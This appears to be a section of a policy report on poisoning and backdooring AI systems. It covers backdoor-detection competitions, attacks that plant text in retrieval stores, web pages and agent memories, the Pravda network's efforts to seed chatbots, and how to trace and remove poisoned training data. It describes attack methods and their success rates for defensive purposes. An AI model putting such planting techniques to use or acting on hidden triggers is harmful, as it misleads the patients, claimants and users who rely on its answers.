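*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the programme as a series of competitions. Testers at NIST and other institutions prepared collections of clean and backdoored models. Research teams wrote detectors, which the testers ran on models the teams had not seen. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and later included text analysis, object detection, malware detection and, in April 2024, large language models.

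The programme's main score was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A ROC-AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. It does not show what share of alarms would be false in practice, because it does not depend on how rare backdoors are. If one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would raise about 50 false alarms for every backdoored model present.

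The teams settled on two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the detector can learn from other models known to be clean or backdoored, but in large models the traces become too faint to detect. Trigger inversion works backwards from a bad output to find an input that causes it. It takes far more computing power but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

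A buyer often has only one suspect model and no reference collection to compare it with. One of the most successful methods for this case trains several "student" models to imitate the suspect, then tests statistically how far they differ from it. If the suspect has a backdoor, the test finds discrepancies, presumably because the students learn the suspect's normal behaviour better than its hidden behaviour.

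Four teams' detectors got perfect scores in the language-model round, yet the report's summary calls large language models a "security crisis" and says that their scale and newer attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. The round's design helps explain the difference, because its triggers and responses were fixed strings of text and each backdoor had to work more than 95% of the time. In newer attacks, the trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation, which is much harder to search for.

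The testers then tried the four detectors on 12 language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied a lot, and at worst it was roughly at the level of guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in a similar test on question-answering models, performance typically dropped by less than 0.05. Still, this is a serious weakness, because an attacker may not need a reliable backdoor. One that works one time in five could be enough if thousands of people use the model or the attacker can try the trigger repeatedly.

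The testers had better results with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal values while it processes a text. They trained probes to detect active backdoors in 40 language models. The median score was 0.993, using the best layer of the model for each backdoor. The average was 0.998 when the bad response always came straight after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. Training the probes required examples containing the trigger, so they can be used to detect a known backdoor but are little use for finding an unknown one.

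False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models can develop weaknesses that look like backdoors. A classifier trained mostly on images of cows on grass may rely on the grass to identify cows, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such weaknesses "natural" Trojans and point out that attackers can exploit them too, so these false alarms are still worth investigating even though nobody planted the weakness.

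The detectors also tended to learn the peculiarities of each round. Many still worked well when a model's architecture or source data changed, but they were very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is a reason for buyers to prefer tests that work in different ways. The programme leaves models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents largely to future research, and these include most of the systems companies now sell.

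The hospital could use its provenance record to make its own reference model by fine-tuning the same base model again on only the staff replies. It would then give both models the contractor's 4,000 patient messages and have a nurse read the replies that differ most. If a trigger is hidden in those messages, this test will set it off without anyone having to guess what it is. Many differences will come from the contractor's style, and a trigger that appears only in the hospital's own records would affect both models equally, but the test requires only one more fine-tuning run.

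## Protecting the data a system uses in operation

A model that passes every test before release can still give a wrong answer later because it takes in new data while in use. For example, a hospital's model might look up a new drug warning before it drafts a reply. Anyone who can edit that warning can change the reply, and the edit won't appear in the records of the training data.

### How data gets in without retraining

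Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means looking up documents before answering. Software splits the documents into passages and computes an embedding for each passage. When a question arrives, the software finds the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's and adds them to the model's input. Deleting a bad passage keeps it out of later lookups, whereas the effects of poisoned training data stay in the model until someone retrains or repairs it.

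Web search works similarly, except that a search engine picks the pages. An agent's memory consists of notes it saves during one task and looks up during another. Sensor readings go directly into the model, while user feedback usually doesn't reach it until the next round of training.

| Route | Who can write to it | When a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Document store | Anyone with upload rights, and outsiders if the store accepts their files | Once the software has indexed it, often within minutes |
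| Stored memory | The agent, which may save what a user or a web page tells it | The next time the agent recalls the note |
| Web search | Anyone with a website or an account on a site such as Wikipedia | Hours or days, once a search engine finds the page |
| Sensor feed | The device's owner, maintenance contractors, or an intruder | Seconds |
| User feedback | Any user | At the next retraining, or at once if ratings affect which passages the system picks |

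In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false web page that ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That speed suggests they found the page through web search rather than in their training data, despite the post's title, because developers do not retrain models that quickly.

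### Experiments on poisoned stores and memories

In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), an early study of this kind of attack, researchers chose a question and a wrong answer, then added five texts supporting that answer to a database of millions. The system gave the wrong answer 90% of the time, and the defences they tested were insufficient.

The millions of legitimate texts gave little protection because the model never received most of them. If the software passes on only the five passages closest to the question, a planted text has to outrank only the other texts on its subject, not the whole store. The attack is narrow, though. At five planted texts per question, changing the answers to 100 unrelated questions would take 500 texts and a good idea of what people were going to ask.

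*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduces the number of poisoned texts to one per question and reports better results than earlier attacks on several datasets. A single text is also harder to find because a duplicate filter has no similar text to match it with.

*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) examines government systems that answer questions about tax and benefits. It cites an experiment in which 10 planted passages had a retrieval success rate of 98.2%. They made up 0.04% of the store, which implies about 25,000 passages. Retrieval success measures how often planted text reaches the model. The model may not use that text in its answer, so the share of wrong answers could be lower.

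Attackers can also add text to public pages that a system reads but its operator doesn't control. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov studied deep-research agents, which search many pages and write a report. According to the online publication Indicator, these agents often rely on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a topic, however the user words the question. Adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages made agents recommend products that don't exist, including a cryptocurrency called BananaCoin.

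Agent memory is open to similar attacks. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on agents for driving, question answering and working with health records. With less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned, the attack succeeded at least 80% of the time on average, while normal performance fell by 1% or less. *AgentPoison* assumed that the attacker could write to the store. In the MINJA experiments (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025), the attacker was an ordinary user who only sent requests. The agent saved misleading records of those exchanges and later used them when answering other people.

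*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) repeated the MINJA attack on health-record agents and found it much less effective when the memory already held genuine records, as it would in most working systems. The study also tried filtering memories by trust score, but a strict threshold could reject every entry and a loose one let subtle attacks through. Giving each user a separate memory is a simpler defence, because MINJA relies on one user's records reaching another.

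All these success rates apply only after the attacker has placed the text. Placing it may be the hardest part of attacking a store that only a few people can edit.

### A benefits agency's document store

Suppose a benefits agency runs an assistant that answers claimants' questions and drafts letters. Claimants have 30 days to appeal against a decision, and 300 people a day ask about this deadline. The assistant draws on a store of official rules written by 12 policy staff, working notes by 300 caseworkers, and documents that claimants send in. An intruder uses a caseworker's stolen password to upload a note stating that the deadline is now 14 days.

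With no other controls, the assistant can start repeating the note within minutes. If nobody notices until Thursday morning, up to 900 people may get the wrong deadline, and some of them will give up appeals they could have won.

The agency should first restrict who can write to its data. It should keep the rules, the notes and the claimants' documents in separate collections, and let only the 12 policy staff change the rules. The stolen password would then give access only to the notes. The assistant should be able to read all three collections but not add to them.

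Next, the agency labels every item with its source and a trust level: high for rules, medium for notes and low for anything from outside. The upload system sets the level according to the account used for the upload, because a forger can mark a document as official. When the software splits a document into passages, each passage has to keep the document's label. A summary or memory written by the assistant should get the lowest trust level among its sources. Otherwise, a claimant's false statement could become trusted because the assistant had summarised it. Signing each passage together with its label makes later changes to either detectable.

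New notes then wait for review. A second caseworker reads each one, and software puts 200 standard questions to the assistant with and without the note. In this case, the answer about appeals changes from 30 days to 14, and the reviewer can check that against the rules in a minute. Reviewing forty new notes a day at five minutes each would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. The comparison misses any note that affects only questions outside the 200. Waiting can also do harm when the law really does change overnight, so the agency needs a fast route that requires two approvers.

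In case a bad note gets past the reviewer, the agency limits what less trusted text can cause the system to do. The assistant can base answers about deadlines, eligibility or payments only on rules, and if it finds no rule, it passes the question to a caseworker. Once it has read a claimant's document, it cannot change bank details, send money or save a memory for that case until a person approves. Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits, because text that misleads the model might also cause it to ignore its instructions.

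This is probably the most valuable control, because it works even if nobody recognises that the data is poisoned. The intruder's note could sit in the store for months without changing the deadline the assistant gives claimants. However, the limit makes the assistant less useful, because more questions are referred to staff, and it fails if the intruder has a policy writer's password.

The agency also keeps old versions of the store and logs which version and passages the assistant used for each answer. On Thursday, staff can restore the previous Friday's version, add back the genuine notes written since, and list the claimants who need a correction. They must then delete any saved answers and memories based on the false note, or the assistant may keep repeating it.

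Web pages and user ratings need the same treatment. The agency cannot control who publishes on the web, but it can limit searches to a list of approved sites and give everything else a low trust level. It should record the account and date of each rating, cap the number each account can submit, and screen ratings before using them for training.

### Drift and slow attacks

Much of the change in the data a deployed system receives has innocent causes, such as rising prices, new household appliances, or a company merger that changes who logs in to which system. This drift makes a model trained on older data less accurate. NSA and its partners recommend monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing their statistics with those of the training data, and regularly retraining on current data. Retraining is the wrong response to an attack, however, because it adds the poisoned operational data to the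 training data.

One of the agencies' own examples of drift contradicts their rule of thumb that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. When a feed switches from miles to kilometres, every value rises by 61% at once, and an operator following the rule would suspect an attack.

A patient attacker can exploit the opposite error. Suppose a grid operator forecasts demand from 50 meters and has set an alarm to go off if their average changes by more than 3% in a week. That average could rise by 1 kilowatt a week for two different reasons. Heat pumps might be becoming popular, adding 1 kilowatt a week to every meter's reading. Or real demand might be flat while an intruder who controls a gateway, the device that forwards readings from five of the meters, adds 10 kilowatts a week to each of those five.

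| Week | Average in both cases (kW) | Change from previous week | Every meter, heat pumps | 45 honest meters, attack | 5 altered meters, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 101 | 1.0% | 101 | 100 | 110 |
| 4 | 104 | 1.0% | 104 | 100 | 140 |
| 8 | 108 | 0.9% | 108 | 100 | 180 |
| 12 | 112 | 0.9% | 112 | 100 | 220 |

The two averages are identical, and neither comes close to triggering the alarm. An intruder who made the whole change at once would have raised the average by 12% and triggered it. The operator could add a second alarm for any average more than 10% above week 0. That alarm would go off in week 11 in both cases, so the operator could not tell from it which one was an attack.

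Source records help to tell a real rise in demand from false readings. If the operator stores the meter and gateway with each reading, an analyst can see that the entire rise comes from five meters behind one gateway, and the maintenance log may show that somebody changed the gateway's settings in week 0. This doesn't prove tampering, because a new factory could cause the same pattern. A separate instrument on the supply line would show whether the rise is real. If it still measures 5,000 kilowatts when the 50 meters add up to 5,600, the meter readings are wrong.

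An intruder with access to every gateway could spread the increase evenly so that nothing suspicious would show in the breakdown by source. The supply-line measurement would still expose this unless the intruder controlled that instrument too. The agencies' rule is reasonable for deciding which alarms to investigate first, but a slow change could still be the result of an attack.

### The Pravda network

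The Pravda network is the best-known attempt by outsiders to get false material into AI systems. It is a group of pro-Russian websites with no connection to the newspaper Pravda. CheckFirst's *“Pravda” Network* links it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Crimea, and notes that the French agency Viginum exposed it in February 2024. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites, which only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers.

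*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025), a report for NewsGuard, says the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day. Few people read the articles. Some of the pages get around 1,000 visitors a month, according to a NewsGuard figure cited by DW, compared with more than 14.4 million visits to the website of the Russian state broadcaster RT.

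Output may have fallen since then, at least in German. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty*, a Czech report on research by the German broadcaster NDR, puts the German edition's output at over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day. In June 2026 the average was 100 a day.

The articles' small readership is the main reason to think they are meant for machines. The American Sunlight Project, a US research group, named the tactic of flooding the web with material so that language models will repeat it "LLM grooming". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the group describes LLM grooming only as the network's potential intent.

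The evidence of intent is more direct for another Russian operation, the Social Design Agency. Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes leaked documents in which the agency proposed about 200,000 web pages for Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) covers what is apparently the same project, a fake German Wikipedia, but states that the 200,000 pages already exist. A proposal alone would not show that the agency carried out its plan.

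### What chatbots find when they search

Sadeghi and Blachez tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers. According to The Decoder, they debunked the claims in 48.2% and gave no clear answer in 18.2%. Sadeghi and Blachez attribute the repetition mainly to data the chatbots retrieved, but answers alone cannot show whether a chatbot found a claim by searching or learned it in training.

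Links to the Pravda network had also spread to sites that people trust more. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), by DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, found them in Wikipedia's source lists and in X's Community Notes. A link in Wikipedia could help the material reach chatbots in both ways, because chatbots search Wikipedia and developers train models on it.

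*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), is the main challenge to NewsGuard's conclusion. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure ones, and for counting claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Their own explanation is data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. When a chatbot searches for such a subject, Pravda is sometimes the only source it can find.

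In April 2025, researchers put each of 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times from each of two countries, and got 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four (8%) linked to Pravda sites, and only four of those used the link to support the claim. All 34 came from the ten narrow prompts, five of which were NewsGuard's and five written to match Pravda stories. The other three prompts, about widely debunked claims, produced no Pravda links in 96 answers.

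This is good evidence that people who ask ordinary questions rarely get Pravda as a source, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will be the only source on many small subjects, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void on purpose. Lawfare also argues that both explanations apply. The chatbots were connected to search engines, so the study provides little evidence about what their models learned in training.

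Later studies found plenty of Russian state material in chatbots' answers but little from Pravda. In *Talking points*, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. About 18% of 300 answers cited sources tied to the Russian state, but only two links led to the Pravda network. The chatbots cited state-linked sources in 11% of answers to neutral questions and 24% of answers to requests for material supporting a pro-Russian view. In NDR's test, chatbots named Pravda as a source in two of 30 queries.

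American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* used the 18% figure to estimate that people in the European Union see at least 504,060 Russian-influenced answers a month. The group calls this conservative, partly because it assumes that each person who gets news from chatbots visits only once a month. But two-thirds of the questions behind the 18% were slanted. Using the 11% figure for neutral questions would lower the estimate to about 308,000, and very few of those answers would involve Pravda.

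The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from another source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a sanctioned Russian influence operation. Miller's *AI Manipulation* reports that 16.6% of the 3,000 answers served its propaganda. Jauns.lv's *Krievija mērķtiecīgi “indē” mākslīgo intelektu*, a Latvian report, says the models rejected the claims in 52% of answers and that those tested included the fairly small GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3.2. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a sharply critical blog post, accepts that chatbots go along with leading questions about invented stories, but argues that this does not show Russia built the sites to fool AI.

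The latest results look much worse, mainly because *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (Global Disinformation Index, October 2026) asked only about subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70% of 128 answers and Mistral Large in 71%. Claude flagged or contradicted the claims it repeated 60% of the time, and Mistral 20%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave four kinds of answer, from "no evidence" to a plain yes. These figures measure how models handle such data voids, not how often users run into them, and they cover Russian state media as well as networks like Pravda.

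GDI also tried giving Claude's search a list of 191 sites to exclude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), although 34 is too few to rule out an effect. One possible reason is that the same claims reach chatbots through unlisted sites. Maristany de las Casas found ChatGPT citing an RT article that an Azerbaijani site had reposted. A trust label based only on the web address would not have shown that the text came from RT, so the label needs to record where the text first appeared.

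### Pravda pages in training data

The evidence that models have learned from Pravda is much weaker. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that the number of English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl rose from 37 in November 2024 to roughly 40,000 a year later. A single monthly crawl holds about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in one crawl, they would be 0.002% of it.

To check whether models memorise such material, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, the opening of a known article to continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 RT article about biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it did not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, a site in another Russian campaign, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. Material in Common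 Crawl therefore does not necessarily end up in a model. The test could not cover Pravda itself, because the model's training data ends in December 2023 and most Pravda articles are newer.

DFRLab nevertheless expects the Pravda pages to "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on issues of interest to Russian foreign policy. The 250-document study, which DFRLab cites, does not directly support this forecast, because Pravda's articles contain no trigger. The company bias that Graf and colleagues planted is a closer comparison, but their poison's share of the data was about 50 times the largest share Pravda could have of a crawl, and most of its effect still disappeared after instruction tuning. DFRLab's concern is more plausible for small subjects and less common languages, where a few thousand articles could be a large part of the text a model has on that subject or in that language.

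Quality filters may not remove contaminated documents. Brandizzi searched NVIDIA's Nemotron training dataset and counted 30 contaminated documents per million in its high-quality part and two per million in its low-quality part (*The Digital Poisoners*, a personal newsletter). The difference could arise because text copied from professional news outlets is usually fluent.

Developers can remove known sites by name before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers excluded the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language data by topic. To find out whether Pravda's articles have had any lasting effect, researchers would need to repeat DFRLab's completion test on a large open base model trained on data from 2025 or later.

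## Tracing and removing poisoned data after an incident

DFRLab started with a known article and checked whether a model had learned it. After an incident, a team instead starts with a bad answer and has to find the data that caused it, identify the other models that learned from that data, and decide what to withdraw.

### The same search with and without records

Suppose that in September a nurse at the hospital sees a draft reply telling a patient with chest pain to ring back on Monday. The patient's message also mentioned the hospital car park. When she deletes the sentence about the car park and tries again, the new draft tells the patient to call an ambulance. The hospital turns off automatic drafting at once, because finding the cause may take days. The team then repeats the test with document retrieval switched off. The bad advice still appears, so the cause is probably in the training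 data.

A text search of the 33,000 rows finds 390 that mention the car park, 290 from staff and 100 from the contractor. The contractor's writers made up the patients' messages as well as the replies. According to the writer codes, W07 wrote 62 of those 100 rows and the other 19 writers wrote two each. The nurse reads all 390 and finds 60 replies that dismiss an emergency, all by W07. She then reads his other 138 rows and finds 25 more bad replies, all to patients who mention the pharmacy queue. At one row a minute, the reading takes just under nine hours.

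Without writer codes, the nurse can still find the first 60 bad replies by searching for the car park. But she has no reason to search for the pharmacy queue, so to find the other 25 she would have to read the remaining 32,610 rows, which is about 14 weeks of full-time work. If the hospital deleted only the 60 and retrained, the 25 would stay in the data, and 20 poisoned examples were enough in one of the GPT-3.5-Turbo tests.

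The hospital also has to find the other affected models. It runs 12, and its records show that two were trained on this dataset. A third, the pharmacy's assistant, was fine-tuned further from the June reply model, and a fourth was trained on the June model's drafts. NSA and its partners warn that bad data can compromise models built on a compromised model, and advise tracking training data from each model to those built on it. Without those records, all 12 models would be suspect. The team could test each one with messages about the car park, but a model that passed might still react to messages about the pharmacy queue.

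| | With row and model records | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Rows to read for the car-park replies | 390 | 390 |
| Further rows to read for the rest | 138 | 32,610 |
| Reading time | 8.8 hours | 550 hours |
| Models under suspicion | 4 | 12 |

Both searches depended on a nurse noticing the car park. If the trigger had been an anxious tone, the team would have had no word to search for and would have needed a technical way to link the model's behaviour to its data.

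### Influence estimates

An influence estimate predicts how a model's answer would have changed if one example had been missing from its training data. Retraining without each example in turn would give the true answer. But the June model learned from 30,000 of the 33,000 rows (the other 3,000 were kept for testing), so the hospital would need 30,000 training runs. Most estimates use gradients instead. An example's gradient lists how fast the model's loss on that example changes as each parameter changes. The simplest method multiplies the gradients of the bad answer and a training example, parameter by parameter, and adds up the products:

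score = g_answer · g_example

Suppose a model has two parameters and a bad answer has the gradient (3, 1). A training example with gradient (2, 1) scores 3×2 + 1×1 = 7, so training on it made the bad answer more likely. An example with gradient (−1, 3) scores 0, so it had no effect, and one with gradient (−2, 0) scores −6, so it made the bad answer less likely.

A large language model has billions of parameters, so each example's gradient has billions of entries. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) computed such estimates for models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four high-end graphics processors. Each run covered only 512 passages of 512 tokens, about a millionth of the text used to train the largest model in the 250-document study. They checked accuracy on smaller models, with up to 7 billion parameters, by repeating the training 50 times, leaving out a different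 passage each time. For GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the best estimates had a rank correlation of 0.845 with the real changes, where 1 is perfect agreement. The passages were ordinary text, so these tests do not show how well the method finds poison.

Tests closer to a real investigation are less encouraging. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) looked for the training examples behind a backdoor in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The best way to define the bad behaviour depended on the kind of corruption and the method used to estimate influence. The hospital might therefore get one list of examples by asking why the model said "Monday" and another by asking why it did not say "ambulance". *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates poorly predicted what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data.

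These weaknesses matter most in a dispute between the hospital and the contractor. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The hospital should therefore use more than one method and confirm the result by retraining without the suspect rows. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) still calls finding the most influential training data a "fundamental open problem".

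Influence methods normally need the training data, which the hospital may have had to delete for privacy reasons. *UTrace* (2024) points out that gradients saved during training can be used for tracing after the data is gone, though they take a lot of storage.

### Tracing a fault in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced an accidental fault in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. Before preference training, the model refused almost all harmful requests that ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit. After this training, it complied with 7.6% of them. The training data consisted of 378,341 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. In some pairs, the harmful answer was the one marked as better.

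The researchers compared the model's internal values for harmful and harmless answers, then ranked the pairs by how strongly each would push the model towards harmful answers. Ranking every pair this way cost $30, compared with $320 for a gradient method and $500 for having a language model rate the answers for toxicity. When they removed the 30,000 pairs that the cheapest method ranked highest and retrained, the harmful response rate fell to 2.9%. Removing 30,000 random pairs lowered it only to 6.7%. When they removed only 3,000 pairs, the cheapest method did worse than the other two, with a rate of 5.1% against 3.5% and 3.8%.

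The largest improvement depended on provenance. The researchers knew which of twenty language models had written each answer. They removed all the data from the four models most over-represented among the top-ranked pairs and retrained. With the best ranking method, this cut the rate by 85%, to 1.2%. The study covers one fault in one family of models, but it supports removing a whole source when many of its records look bad. The study was possible only because OLMo's developer publishes its training data and intermediate models.

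### Forensic search and text matching

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a tool for finding the training files that taught a code-writing model to produce unsafe code. A language model first describes what is wrong with the reported code. CodeTracer then finds the 500 training files most similar to that code, and the language model judges whether each one does the same unsafe thing. Most tests used 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files, took 47 seconds and cost $0.33 per report. It also worked with 8 million clean files.

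In one test on 80,000 files, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 clean files, twice the number of poisoned ones. A person should therefore read the flagged files before anyone deletes them or accuses whoever wrote them. Human review is also needed because an attacker could submit false reports to get good data removed. CodeTracer might suit the hospital's problem, since the hospital model's bad replies resemble W07's, but Gao and colleagues tested it only on code.

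The older approach searches by clustering. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) groups the training examples and repeatedly discards groups that did not contribute to the error, until only suspects remain. It missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files in the CodeTracer tests. The developers of a competing tool ran those tests, but *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also found that the method performed below its best on unbalanced training data.

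*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) introduced a tool of the same name that searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches to a model's output. It finds the longest stretches of output that also occur in the training data, then ranks the documents that contain them. The search uses a sorted index and halves the remaining entries at each step, so even a trillion entries take only about 40 steps.

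This works well if the model has copied its source, but small changes break the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than the comparison method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind on a score for how high each method ranked the true source. A match also does not prove that the matched text caused the output, because a phrase like "Ring back on Monday" probably appears in many honest replies to patients with minor complaints.

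### Choosing a remedy

The easiest remedy is deleting a bad document from a retrieval store. However, an attacker may have planted several copies, and another can take its place. RAGForensics, the method in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), therefore repeatedly retrieves the texts closest to the question and identifies the ones responsible for the wrong answer, until no poisoned text remains among the top results. Checking the entire store would take far more computation and would probably flag clean texts as poisoned.

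Returning to an earlier model is also quick if a clean one exists. The pharmacy can go back to the assistant it used until August, which was built on a different model. The hospital had no reply model before June, so its staff must write replies by hand for now. *AI Integrity* opens with an invented incident in which a company discovers a backdoor in its coding agent after nine months. If that company deleted old models after six months, it would have no clean one to return to.

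Withdrawing a model does not correct its past output. If the hospital's model drafted 150 replies a day for 90 days, staff have 13,500 to consider. Perhaps 1% of the patients mentioned the car park and another 1% the pharmacy queue. If the hospital kept the messages and replies, staff can find those 270 cases and read them in four and a half hours, at a minute each. Otherwise, the hospital may have to contact everyone who received a reply.

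Retraining without the suspect data is the most reliable repair, provided all the poison is gone. In experiments reported in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of the training data, then retrained without the manipulated records they had identified. The harm remained even when they had identified 80% of them, which would leave 100 manipulated records in a dataset of 50,000. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that a model retrained with any remaining poison learns the same trigger.

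The hospital should therefore not delete only the replies that look bad. Deleting all of W07's rows removes 0.6% of the data and gets rid of the poison if he acted alone. Deleting the contractor's whole file removes 12% but also protects against an accomplice, so it is safer until someone has checked the other 19 writers. The new training run must start from the original base model, because the June model already contains the backdoor. The hospital only has to repeat fine-tuning, but a developer with poisoned pretraining data would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive part of building a model.

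### Whether unlearning removes poison

Machine unlearning aims to adjust an existing model, instead of retraining it from scratch, so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain records. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods on a small image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. No method removed every type of poison, even though the methods were given every poisoned record and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training.

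Unlearning worked best against poison that lowered overall accuracy. In one test, 1,250 poisoned pictures out of 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Further training on clean pictures raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a model retrained without the poison. But the same method usually failed against poison aimed at particular pictures. Two other methods left the classifier no more accurate than random guessing among its ten categories.

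The researchers suggest that poison moves a model's parameters further than ordinary records do, and in directions that training on clean data does not correct. They checked this explanation only on simpler models. In their experiments, most of the methods looked successful on a standard test of whether a model still remembers deleted records, but a more sensitive test showed that traces remained. If a supplier claims to have unlearned W07's replies, the hospital should send the model messages about the car park and the pharmacy queue instead of relying on a memory test.

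*MUBox* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after trying to remove 2,500 and 5,000 poisoned pictures from the same type of classifier. Success varied with the attack and its settings. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that attackers can also choose data that makes unlearning slow.

Unlearning may have an advantage over retraining when investigators have found only some of the poison. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens parameters especially important to the unwanted records, removed one kind of backdoor when given just 10% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's improved version reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68% to 1.41%. However, the original method was among the eight that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested, and it did not fully remove their poisons even when given a complete list of the poisoned records.

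All these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the results are little evidence of whether unlearning would work on a leading language model. The hospital can retrain and should do so. A developer that cannot retrain soon might use unlearning as a temporary measure, while keeping the model away from decisions that could hurt someone.

### Rehearsing the search

*AI Integrity* recommends that the US government organise exercises in which private security companies try to poison frontier models and intelligence agencies test the developers' infrastructure. These exercises and the smaller drill described below are proposals rather than documented practice.

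The hospital's data manager adds 30 harmless marked rows to a copy of the dataset, under one writer's code. The rows give opening hours for a clinic that does not exist. She trains a test model on the copy and builds a second model from the first. A separate team receives one wrong answer from the second model and has to trace it back to the rows. Neither model should answer patients, and the data manager deletes the copy afterwards.

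The hospital should measure three things:

- **Share of data with a verified origin.** A row counts only if someone has checked its recorded origin against other evidence, such as the contractor's login records. If 31,350 of the 33,000 rows pass, the share is 95%. But if all 1,650 failures are in the contractor's file, only 59% of that source is verified, so the hospital needs a figure for each source.
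- **Time to trace a marked record.** The clock runs from the wrong answer until the team has named the rows, the writer and both models. The hospital should also count what the team missed, because a fast search that overlooks the second model would leave a poisoned model in use.
- **Time to restore a clean version.** This runs from the decision to withdraw the model until a replacement has passed its tests and is ready for use. The hospital may discover that retraining takes an afternoon but finding the settings from June takes three days.

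The hospital could then hide the writer codes and repeat the drill with new marked rows. Comparing the tracing times would show how much time the codes save, which would help the data manager justify the cost of keeping them.

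## Setting data security terms for suppliers

The hospital could trace W07's replies because its contractor had delivered a writer code with every row. If the contractor had withheld the codes, or deleted them once it was paid, the hospital would have had grounds for complaint only if the contract required the contractor to deliver them. Buyers should ask for these records before they sign, while the supplier still wants the business.

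### Buying a model that someone else trained

A public body that buys a finished language model usually knows less about its data than the hospital knew about the replies. In 2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026). The department did not gather the text used to train these models. If it trained its own models, it would still have this problem because it would need huge amounts of text from the web.

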